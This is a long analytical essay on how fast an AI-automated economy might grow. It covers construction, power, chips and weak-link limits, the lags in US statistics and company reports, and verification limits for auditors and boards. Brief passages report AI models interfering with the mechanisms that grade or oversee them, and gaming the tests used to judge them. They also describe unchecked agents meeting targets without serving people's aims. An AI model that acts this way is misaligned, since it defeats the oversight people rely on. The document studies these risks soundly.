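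The remotely operated humanoids in IFR's report fit his view, since a person can evidently do the job through the robot's body. They are also evidence that the software is not ready. But a few pilot projects can't show how well the hardware would hold up over years of factory work. The cost of humanoids is also uncertain. Kommersant cites estimates from April 2025 of hundreds of thousands of dollars to make one, while Binder assumes $30,000. Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla's $20,000 figure for its full-sized Optimus is only a target.

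Many people expect a gradual build-up because new technologies are adopted slowly, and history supports that view. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, concludes that even large gains from AI would take decades to arrive, partly because organisations and politics change slowly.

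Binder replies that businesses would adopt AI workers much as they hire skilled staff, without redesigning everything around a new machine. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also thinks a few years of slow adoption are trivial compared with the uncertainty about whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The comparison with hiring is more convincing for office work than for factories. A firm can start using software the day it signs up, but a robot needs a site and a manufacturer with spare capacity to build it. Even so, the simplified model suggests that reluctant firms couldn't hold growth back for long if a few investors went ahead and could buy the materials and machines they needed.

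### Construction time, electricity and chips

Construction time would delay the first doubling and lengthen the later ones. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* Binder suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish typical buildings in three to six months. The money spent on a building would be tied up for about half that time on average, because builders install materials throughout construction.

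In the table, a one-year lag delays the first doubling by about three years. Each round of new factories needs machines from the round before, so the economy waits again at every step. Binder's preferred lag of up to six months assumes an economy that already has robot builders. Human crews would have to build many of the first factories, probably at closer to ordinary speed.

Electricity slows growth on Binder's path because it is the slowest major industry to expand, and moving away from fossil fuels would slow its expansion further. One reader objected that Binder's solar estimates allowed only four hours of battery storage, far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed that this was too little and that batteries could be expensive, but he still expects the economy to double about every two years without fossil fuels.

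Chips are harder to assess. Another reader expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because extra money may not speed up a complex industry with long lead times. Someone else suggested that factories could expand production of less advanced chips more easily. Binder answered that building more plants would make up for long lead times, but this works only if chipmaking equipment suppliers can also expand.

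By his figures, the electricity and chips needed for the build-up depend heavily on how much computing each robot uses. At the level he assumes, 20 million robots working around the clock require about 670,000 eight-chip servers, which draw 8 gigawatts. The robots draw another 20 gigawatts, at about one kilowatt each. If robots need a hundred times more computing, the servers alone would draw 800 gigawatts, more than all American power stations now generate on average. Electricity and chips would then both hold back the build-up until engineers made the AI more efficient.

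### Tasks that machines cannot do

If people still had to do some of the work, the number of people could cap the size of the economy. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back overall output. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

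Suppose tasks that make up a share s of the economy became free and unlimited while every other task stayed at today's level. Output would then multiply by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5, free software would raise output by about 2%. Conversable Economist also reports Jones's illustration that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% for s = 50% if σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, output would double. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for an economy with such AI.

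Binder argues that people could do more of the tasks left to them than they do today. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, the workers who had done the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The limit on growth is one divided by the share of work left to people.

| Share of work left to people | Largest possible output | Doublings before the cap |
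|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 1 |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy is 20 times larger. In his model, that would be six or seven years after the start if plants ran day and night without construction lags. He seems optimistic about how easily people can change jobs. If the remaining task were repairing chipmaking machines, most former accountants couldn't do it without years of training, and the economy would hit the cap much earlier. Retraining would be less of a problem if the remaining work were something many people could learn quickly, such as carrying parts between machines.

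In simulations from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links (the tasks that hold back total output) disappear.

Others who take AI seriously dispute these dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario, but the blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no "digital workers"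 whose numbers could grow with investment, although human labour is its main drag on growth. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them.

Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario also ends in an explosion, so they and Binder disagree less about what full automation would do than about how soon the last tasks will be automated. Binder's calculation starts after those tasks are automated.

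Cost disease is a related constraint. The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay must keep up with wages elsewhere, so live music becomes expensive compared with factory goods. As in the earlier example of goods and services, this slows GDP growth, but Binder points out that it doesn't limit the number of factories.

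### Raw materials and land

Poorer ores would barely slow an automated economy, according to Binder. After the economy had doubled several times, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. He estimates this would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, lengthening a doubling time of 10 or 11 months by about eight days. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect.

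Oil is different because producers have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest. Binder considers this a limit on today's production methods rather than on growth. Companies already make oil from coal or natural gas, and much of the economy could run on electricity instead, though both would need a great deal of new equipment. Oil scarcity would therefore slow growth, and would cap it only if the substitutes failed. A reader raised a similar worry about gold and silver, with a quick estimate that extracting today's quantities from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder did not answer this worry, though electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose.

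Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create more land. Land limits an economy's final size rather than its early growth, because large countries would still have space for factories after a few more doublings. Shortages near ports and power lines would come much sooner.

### Public choice

Governments could delay, slow or cap the expansion, but some are speeding it up. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China's latest five-year plan puts robotics at the center of its industrial system.

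Binder expects regulation to slow the build-up but thinks it would be very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, the factories and their profits would go to another state. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing the machines, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes". But the machines would also need advanced chips, and a country that couldn't make or buy them would struggle to start.

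Binder's models suggest that limiting investment would mostly delay the build-up, because the automated sector funds its own growth once it exists. A local pause on grid connections, like the one in Texas, would do the same if factories could connect elsewhere. Rules that slow the construction of every factory would have a more lasting effect. For example, if the economy reinvested half its output and permits lengthened the construction lag from six months to a year, Binder's table shows the first doubling of utilities taking 5.8 years instead of 4.3, and the second taking 2.6 years instead of 2.3.

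## How late economic statistics and company reports arrive

Anyone trying to tell whether such a build-up had begun would probably start with official statistics and company accounts. The fastest US figures come out within weeks, but the most detailed take most of a decade. The United States is a fair test of what statistics can do, because Brookings (2026) still describes its statistical system as the global gold standard, though it warns that staff cuts could end that status.

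### From first estimate to full count

Most of the delay in the monthly jobs report comes from waiting for employers to reply. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The bureau starts collecting answers on the first business day after the 12th, stops on the Monday before publication and usually publishes on the first Friday of the next month. The report therefore appears about three weeks after the period it covers, and the bureau spends only the last four days turning the answers into a national figure.

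Many employers miss the deadline for the first estimate. In 2024 that estimate used answers from 60.4% of participating employers on average, the second from 89% and the third from 90.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The bureau revises its figure each time. Every February it also checks the previous March's figure against the records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Those records cover about 97% of jobs, whereas the sample covers about 26%.

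GAO gives the July 2023 jobs figure as an example. BLS first announced that employers had added 187,000 jobs that month. It revised the number to 157,000 in September, 236,000 in October, 184,000 in February 2024 and 148,000 in February 2025, a year and a half after the first announcement.

After BLS projected an unusually large downward correction to its jobs data in 2024, senators asked whether it could wait for more reliable data before publishing (Treasury & Risk, *Question of speed vs accuracy of US jobs data rekindled*, 2025). Waiting would do little harm at today's growth rate. The economy grows by about 0.3% in the two months between the first and third estimates, but it would grow by 12% in that time if it doubled every year.

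Other statistics also start as quick estimates and improve slowly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends and its third about three months after. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the January 2026 figures from its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* on 13 March, six weeks after the month ended. Every five years the Census Bureau questions businesses in much more detail for the Economic Census, and the first results take about a year. BEA then takes years to turn those answers into detailed input-output tables, which is why Binder was still using the 2017 set in August 2026.

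The table shows how much an economy would grow between the end of the period a source describes and the source's publication, using the earlier formula, 2^(L/T). A doubling time T of 35 years is roughly today's pace.

| Source | What it measures | Delay | T = 35 years | T = 2 years | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau AI-use survey | Share of firms using AI | About 2 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
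| Jobs report, first estimate | Employees on payrolls | 3 weeks | 0.1% | 2% | 4% |
| GDP, first estimate | Value of output | 1 month | 0.2% | 3% | 6% |
| Quarterly company report | Sales, profits and debts of a listed company | 40 days | 0.2% | 4% | 8% |
| Job openings survey | Vacancies, hiring and departures | 6 weeks | 0.2% | 4% | 8% |
| Annual company report | The same as the quarterly report, but audited | 60 days | 0.3% | 6% | 12% |
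| GDP, third estimate | Value of output | 3 months | 0.5% | 9% | 19% |
| Full job count | About 97% of jobs | 11 months | 2% | 37% | 89% |
| Economic Census, first results | Sales, staff and pay by industry | 1 year | 2% | 41% | 100% |
| Detailed input-output tables | What each industry buys from every other | 8.6 years so far | 19% | To 20 times its size | To 390 times its size |

These are minimum delays, because somebody still has to read the figures and decide what to do. The early figures are fairly reliable. An official who missed 6% of GDP would be badly informed but would still have a rough picture of the economy. But the early figures are mostly totals, so an official needs the kind of detail in the last two rows to see factories selling machine tools to one another instead of cars to households.

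Economic totals can also hide a small sector. Suppose automated firms produce 0.1% of an economy's output and double every year. They add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and don't add more than one point until the fifth year. Ordinary fluctuations in growth could hide them until then. After five more doublings, they would be as large as the whole original economy.

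### How fast growth would distort the figures

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose a factory sells 1,000 robots for $100,000 each and a year later sells 2,000 for $50,000 each, for sales of $100 million in both years. If the index records the full 50% price fall, measured output doubles. If it records a fall of only 25%, measured output rises by a third. An index can easily miss part of the fall because it works best when it compares the same model on two dates, and a factory that redesigned its robots every few months would rarely sell the same model for long.

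Even with perfect price data, statisticians must choose which year's prices to use. Suppose people spend $50 on robots and $50 on services, and over three years robots become eight times as plentiful and cost an eighth as much. People still spend $100 in total. Output has grown to 4.5 times its original size at the first year's prices, but only 1.8 times at the last year's. The American method calculates growth both ways for each pair of neighbouring years, averages the two answers, and multiplies the yearly averages together, which gives 2.8. All three figures are correct, but an inspector could not learn from any of them that there are eight times as many robots.

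New firms cause a different error because BLS learns about them from records that arrive late. It estimates the jobs at firms that have just opened or closed with a model based on past patterns. GAO reports that this works in stable conditions but can lead to larger corrections when the economy turns suddenly, as it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. One person GAO interviewed said the jobs report did not fully capture the March 2020 business closures until May. BLS adjusted the model in February 2026 to make its estimates more accurate.

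A fully automated firm would be harder to detect because it has no employees. The most complete count of jobs relies on unemployment insurance records, so it would miss such a firm however many factories it built. The tax authorities would still receive the firm's income tax return, but the jobs figures would reflect its growth only indirectly, for example when its competitors laid off workers.

Trade between firms in the same group is also hard to track. If a mining company sells ore to an independent steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot maker, statisticians can count two sales before the first robot leaves the factory. If one group owns all three companies, its published accounts leave out the sales between them. If the group also keeps the robots to build more factories, the accounts show no sales, only capital spending equal to what the robots cost to make. If the cost per robot halved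 while the number of robots doubled, that spending would not change.

Payments that software makes without human involvement are mostly uncounted. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) concluded that no comparable worldwide data exist yet on the tasks that firms hand over to AI, the transactions that software settles or the occasions when people override it. They also did not combine the existing surveys of AI use, because the surveys cover different groups of firms and define AI use differently.

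A single survey can have the same problem when its wording changes. The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to about 18%. Anyone who compared the two figures without knowing about the change would wrongly conclude that AI use had nearly doubled in a few weeks. The new question is better for spotting automated management, since the old one could miss a company that used AI only for purchasing and accounts.

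### Fewer answers and less detail

Surveys also provide less information when fewer people answer them. GAO found that between 2015 and 2025 the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey. (The 42% counts every employer in the sample, whereas the 90.9% above counts only those that had agreed to take part.) Because of the falling response, BLS cut the number of monthly employer-survey estimates it aims to publish from 25,450 to 22,900 in five years, dropping job figures for industries such as breakfast cereal manufacturing. Losing the cereal figures does little harm, but similar cuts could hide a small industry that suddenly grows, which officials would want to know about.

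The random error in the totals matters less. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column, puts the margin of error in the monthly jobs figure at about 122,000, so around half of the monthly changes reported in 2026 are too small to distinguish from zero. An error of that size can hide a slowdown, but not output growth of 6% a month. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) finds that revisions to the jobs figures tend to be small, although they have increased.

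Automated firms might even improve the response rate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the share of participating employers who answered in time for the first estimate rose steadily from 1981 to 2015, as BLS replaced postal forms with telephone and electronic reporting. A company run by software could reply within minutes, and BLS could then publish its first estimate much sooner.

Confidentiality rules could remove detail from official statistics even if every firm replied to the surveys. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau and BEA to stop adding random noise to published figures to disguise individual firms. The agencies are still allowed to combine figures or withhold them. The order would matter most in an industry with one or two giant producers, where the total would reveal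 each producer's business and the agencies might have to leave it blank. An economy in which a few automated groups grew faster than everyone else could have many such industries.

### Statistical agencies in 2025 and 2026

Pierson and colleagues, who monitor the agencies for the American Statistical Association, found that all 13 main statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025. Four of them matter most for tracking industrial growth.

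| Agency | What it publishes | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs and prices | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | GDP and input-output tables | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| Census Bureau | Business surveys and the Economic Census | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Energy Information Administration | Electricity and fuel | 371 | 246 | −34% |

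The energy staffing figures are full-time equivalents from budget documents, while the others are numbers of employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget has lost about a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009.

Politics also disrupted US statistics in 2025. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025), the president ordered the BLS commissioner's dismissal on 1 August, after a jobs report that revised earlier months. That autumn the federal government shut down for 43 days. The bureau collected, processed and published nothing during the shutdown, and the state system behind the full job count was unavailable throughout, according to slides by Groshen (2026), a former BLS commissioner. Nobody ran the household survey for October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, in a series that goes back to 1948. An economy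 that doubled every year would grow by more than 8% in 43 days.

Some delays have continued. BLS decided to publish its state figures on job openings once a year instead of every month. In October 2026, the Census Bureau released the first results of its largest household survey six weeks late. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported in November that the bureau's calendar listed the next release date as "TBD".

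The agencies have recovered somewhat. Seven were hiring again in 2026, and Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration wanted. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer their survey online from 2027, though officials told GAO that a shortage of money could delay this. All 14 outside experts GAO interviewed agreed that the jobs report arrives early enough for decisions about the economy, but they were judging it for an economy that takes decades to double.

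Congress could also require companies to report on AI directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make major companies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would help measure automation at existing firms, but a company that never employed anyone would have no job cuts to report.

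Private indices come out sooner. The payroll company ADP estimates job growth from the firms whose wages it handles, and the corporate-card company Ramp tracks how many of its customers pay for AI products. Those customers may not resemble other firms, and neither company has to keep publishing.

### Company reports twice a year

Listed American companies file three quarterly reports and an annual report each year. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, proposed letting them replace the quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), the half-yearly report would contain the same kind of information as a quarterly report and have the same deadline, 40 or 45 days after the period ends. A company would choose by ticking a box on its annual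 report and could not change that choice until the following year.

Replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones would lengthen investors' longest wait for full figures by more than the filing deadlines suggest. A large company whose financial year ends in December files its annual report around 1 March. The day before, its investors' newest full figures are for 30 September, five months earlier. With half-yearly reports, they would be for 30 June, eight months earlier.

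| Reporting | Age of the newest figures on 28 February | Growth since then, T = 35 years | T = 2 years | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 5 months | 0.8% | 16% | 33% |
| Half-yearly | 8 months | 1.3% | 26% | 59% |

At today's growth rates, the difference between quarterly and half-yearly reports is small, so supporters of the change have good reason not to worry about it. The SEC estimates that the change would save companies more than $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). The SEC required only half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970, and Hong Kong, Australia and most of Europe use that schedule now. Britain dropped compulsory quarterly reports in 2014, but many British companies still publish them because investors want them. Studies have found no major differences in financial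 performance at companies that chose half-yearly reports, but none of those companies was doubling in size every year.

Opponents worry that ordinary investors would fall behind institutions, which can buy other data. Jason Moser, an analyst at the investment company Motley Fool, shares that worry but expects the vast majority of companies to keep reporting quarterly, partly because AI makes it easy (The Daily Upside, *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*). Companies also have other reasons to continue, because the S&P 500 share index has its own quarterly reporting rules (McGee, Gillison and Sen, *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*) and lenders will still demand up-to-date figures (Mondaq, *The New SEC Agenda*, 2026). Even those that stopped would still have to announce certain major events as they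 happen.

A group of automated firms that funded its own growth could ignore the reporting demands of lenders and share indices, so it would have the least reason to report more often than the law required.

The proposal had not become a rule by late November 2026. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final rules from the SEC's wider programme in early 2027 and doubts that all of them will outlast the current administration. The firm also puts the number of companies on American exchanges at about 4,700, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. American companies that never sell securities to the public generally don't have to publish accounts, so an automated group of companies that stayed private could grow without filing even a half-yearly report.

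### Would faster data fill the gap?

Officials already have much quicker information than economic statistics and company reports. Data on tax receipts, electricity use and payments arrive within days, and a two-day delay would miss only 0.4% growth even in an economy that doubles every year. These sources would help, but each would miss something important.

Tax data could miss much of the growth, though they look the most promising source because the US Treasury publishes its receipts every working day. The largest daily receipts are the taxes that employers withhold from wages, which could stall or fall as firms replaced workers with machines, even while output soared. Taxes on company profits come in quarterly instalments. Since 2025, American law has let firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year, so a company that reinvested everything might owe very little.

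Electricity would be a better guide because every robot and data centre needs it and grid operators publish demand by the hour. But in Binder's model electricity expands much more slowly than machinery and metals, so an official watching the national total would notice the build-up late. The grid's figures can also leave out power that sites generate themselves. Electricity companies have a meter reading for each large site, so a law that gave officials those readings could let them see where the growth was. Neither the national total nor the site readings would show whether a factory was using the electricity to make cars for families or robots for itself.

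Card payments mostly show what households buy. Firms usually pay one another by bank transfer, and a group that makes its own steel and robots makes no payment for them. Payments in the digital currencies in Critch's story could be easier to track, because many real digital currencies record every payment on a public ledger within minutes. Statisticians would often not know who was paying whom, though.

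Quick data are also hard to interpret without slow data. An analyst can estimate GDP from a rise in card spending only because she has compared the two in the past. If the structure of the economy changed within a year, the old relationship would stop holding long before the next Economic Census supplied data to estimate a new one. One expert GAO interviewed copes with large revisions by averaging three months of jobs figures, but this adds delay because the average is centered a month before the newest figure.

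Some experts would like statistical agencies to make more use of records that governments and businesses already keep, so that fewer people need to fill in surveys. Automated firms would suit this approach because their software could send production records to the agencies every day, but the agencies would have to check them. Today they can compare an employer's wage records with what workers report, or a seller's invoices with the buyer's. A group of firms that employed nobody and traded only with each other would leave few independent records beyond electricity meter readings and whatever an inspector could count at the gate.

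## Why boards, auditors and investors could lose track

Directors and auditors can ask a firm for its records on any day, without waiting for official statistics. But someone also has to check that the work behind the records is correct and is what the owners wanted. Economists writing about AI call this verification. AI can multiply a firm's output within months, while the number of people able to check it grows slowly.

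Suppose an AI drafts 200 contracts a day for a company, and ten lawyers each check 20 of them. If the number of contracts doubles every year, the AI drafts 1,600 a day after three years. The same lawyers can then either read one contract in eight or spend three minutes on each instead of 24.

### The Hollow Economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of growth around this shortage. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people have limited time and learn from experience. The paper calls the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and it divides work into four zones.

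| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products were in the safe zone, because a person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. An agent that manages a firm's suppliers for a year is closer to the risk zone, because its mistakes may take a year to appear.

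Critch's directors gave up their checks because rivals moved faster. Catalini and colleagues add that a firm using unchecked agents keeps the profits while other people bear part of the harm. If many firms do this, they call the result a "Hollow Economy", with very high measured output but little human control. In such an economy, agents meet their targets without giving people what they wanted. For example, a help desk might close 10,000 complaints a day because customers have given up, and its fees would still count towards GDP.

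The model also includes two ways the supply of checkers could shrink. In the "Missing Junior Loop", AI takes over the routine work through which beginners become experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts write down what they know and so help to train their replacements. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. The finding fits the first step of the loop, but it can't show whether there will be too few experts later.

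The loop would also be slow. Suppose a profession has 900 trained members who each work for 30 years, and training takes ten years. If firms stopped hiring beginners today, people already in training would replace everyone who retired for the next decade. Ten years after that, 600 experts would remain. An economy that doubled every year would have grown about 1,000-fold before the first retiree went unreplaced. In an economy growing that fast, the growth in output would matter far more than the loss of juniors.

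The model's worrying results depend on the assumption that checking stays expensive. This is plausible for legal advice or business strategy, but a machine can test a steel bar's strength in minutes, and software can check a formal mathematical proof without understanding it. Much of what factories make may therefore be easier to verify than office work, though judging whether a whole plant is safe is harder.

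Catalini and colleagues also describe verification as the ultimate "weak link", which would remain even if AI did the other 99% of the work. If so, firms that insisted on human checks could not double every year, and the explosion Binder describes would be much slower. Firms could avoid that limit only by checking less or by finding a substitute for human checkers.

### A company that doubled its code

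Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

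The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though part of that increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a gain of about 46% to AI. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant.

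Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, so the counts are approximate.

| What human reviewers did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
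| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes they looked at rose from about 19% to 84%.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or the human reviews had never caught much. The damage may also not have shown up yet, because He and colleagues could not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code would be to maintain.

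They could not measure the value of the extra code either. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, and the company's metric captured the speed-up but not the less thorough reviews. A firm in a Hollow Economy would look like this from the inside, but so would a firm that was simply getting more done. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and a software firm can often undo a bad change quickly, unlike a firm that has poured the foundations of a factory.

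Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, concentrated among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents existed. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. The exception is "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. People reviewed about half of these operators' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the end.

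There is less evidence from other professions. Catalini and colleagues cite field experiments in which management consultants could not reliably tell which tasks AI did well, and trusted it on some that it did badly. Lawyers and accountants could easily make the same mistake, but their review records are mostly confidential, so a study like the one by He and colleagues is harder to do.

### Sampling and AI reviewers

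Auditors have never read everything, and sampling can let them keep up with a great deal of growth without working more hours. An auditor who picks 59 invoices at random and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong. This holds whether the firm sent ten thousand invoices or ten million.

Sampling is less practical for rare disasters, because to be equally confident that fewer than one decision in a million is wrong, she would have to check about three million. It also works poorly for large decisions that a firm makes once, such as where to build a chemical plant. And it is reliable only if the system behaves the same whether or not someone is checking. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors some AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms used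 to grade or oversee them.

Another option is to have AI check AI, as the software company did. If an AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong and a second AI catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.1% of decisions go wrong unnoticed. But if the two systems share blind spots that hide half the errors from the second AI, and it catches nine in ten of the rest, 0.55% go unnoticed, more than five times as many. Anthropic's two vending-machine agents had this problem on a small scale. Buying the reviewer from a different developer should help, though developers train their models on much of the same text.

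AI companies are among the first firms whose own staff find it hard to assess their main product. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on a model the company had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", meaning the results no longer distinguished a stronger model from a weaker one.

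### What directors have to watch

Delaware law expects directors to oversee a business without checking its work themselves. Under a standard that grew out of a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Shareholders rarely win such cases. But in 2019, after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people, the state's Supreme Court let a lawsuit against the company's directors proceed because the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

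The duty to have a reporting system and use it would probably not stop a board from losing track of an automated firm. Directors could meet this duty by reading a weekly safety report from an AI and following up any warnings, even if none of them could tell whether the reports were true.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or legally a person, but a court might treat its report as a company record, or an officer might present the report as her own. The board could then rely on work that no person had checked, provided the directors had no reason to doubt it. In 2023 a Delaware court held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. A firm that replaced its officers with software would have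 no officers to hold to that duty.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects oversight to erode further. Owners employ managers because fixed instructions can't anticipate every change in circumstances. As machines learn to handle more of those changes, he argues, owners gain less from a manager's judgement and could hand even the broad monitoring of the business to machines. The remaining human manager would be more like a trustee who protects property than a director who makes business decisions, and the duties of loyalty and care would matter less. Fagan assumes, without trying to prove it, that full automation is possible in some areas, and he notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion.

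Fagan's most extreme example is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of who owned it were lost, it could keep running, and the tax authorities would not know whom to bill. Fagan would give such a business to the first person who took control of it, and have the government offer a bounty if nobody wanted it.

A human monitor can still be useful after the AI has become better at the job. Suppose an AI makes the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and a director who studies the same question independently is right 80% of the time. They will disagree on 23% of decisions, and the AI will be right in most of those cases, so a director who always overruled it would do harm. But if each disagreement triggered a closer look, the company would examine fewer than a quarter of its decisions and could catch four-fifths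 of the AI's mistakes. The arrangement fails if the director forms her opinion by reading the AI's own report, because she would then tend to agree with its mistakes. It also takes time, which boards in Critch's story decide they can't spare.

### What prices tell investors

Investors depend on what a company discloses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, contains the warning quoted earlier that AI might outrun Anthropic's safeguards. It also states that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes this statement and objects that Anthropic could write it and still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

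According to IBTimes UK, the quotation describes what could happen if models learned to manipulate the tests that people use to judge them, so it is less of an admission than it sounds. Anthropic's statements about its current monitoring are more informative. The company acknowledged that this monitoring does not cover every use of its models, inside or outside the company, and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

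Shareholders may rationally pay a high price for a firm that nobody fully understands, because they can lose only what they invested while their gains have no upper limit. Lenders are more cautious because the most they can gain is their interest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, reports that rating agencies put Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields around 8.5%. If safe government bonds paid 4%, and lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that yield would imply a chance of default of up to 7.5% a year.

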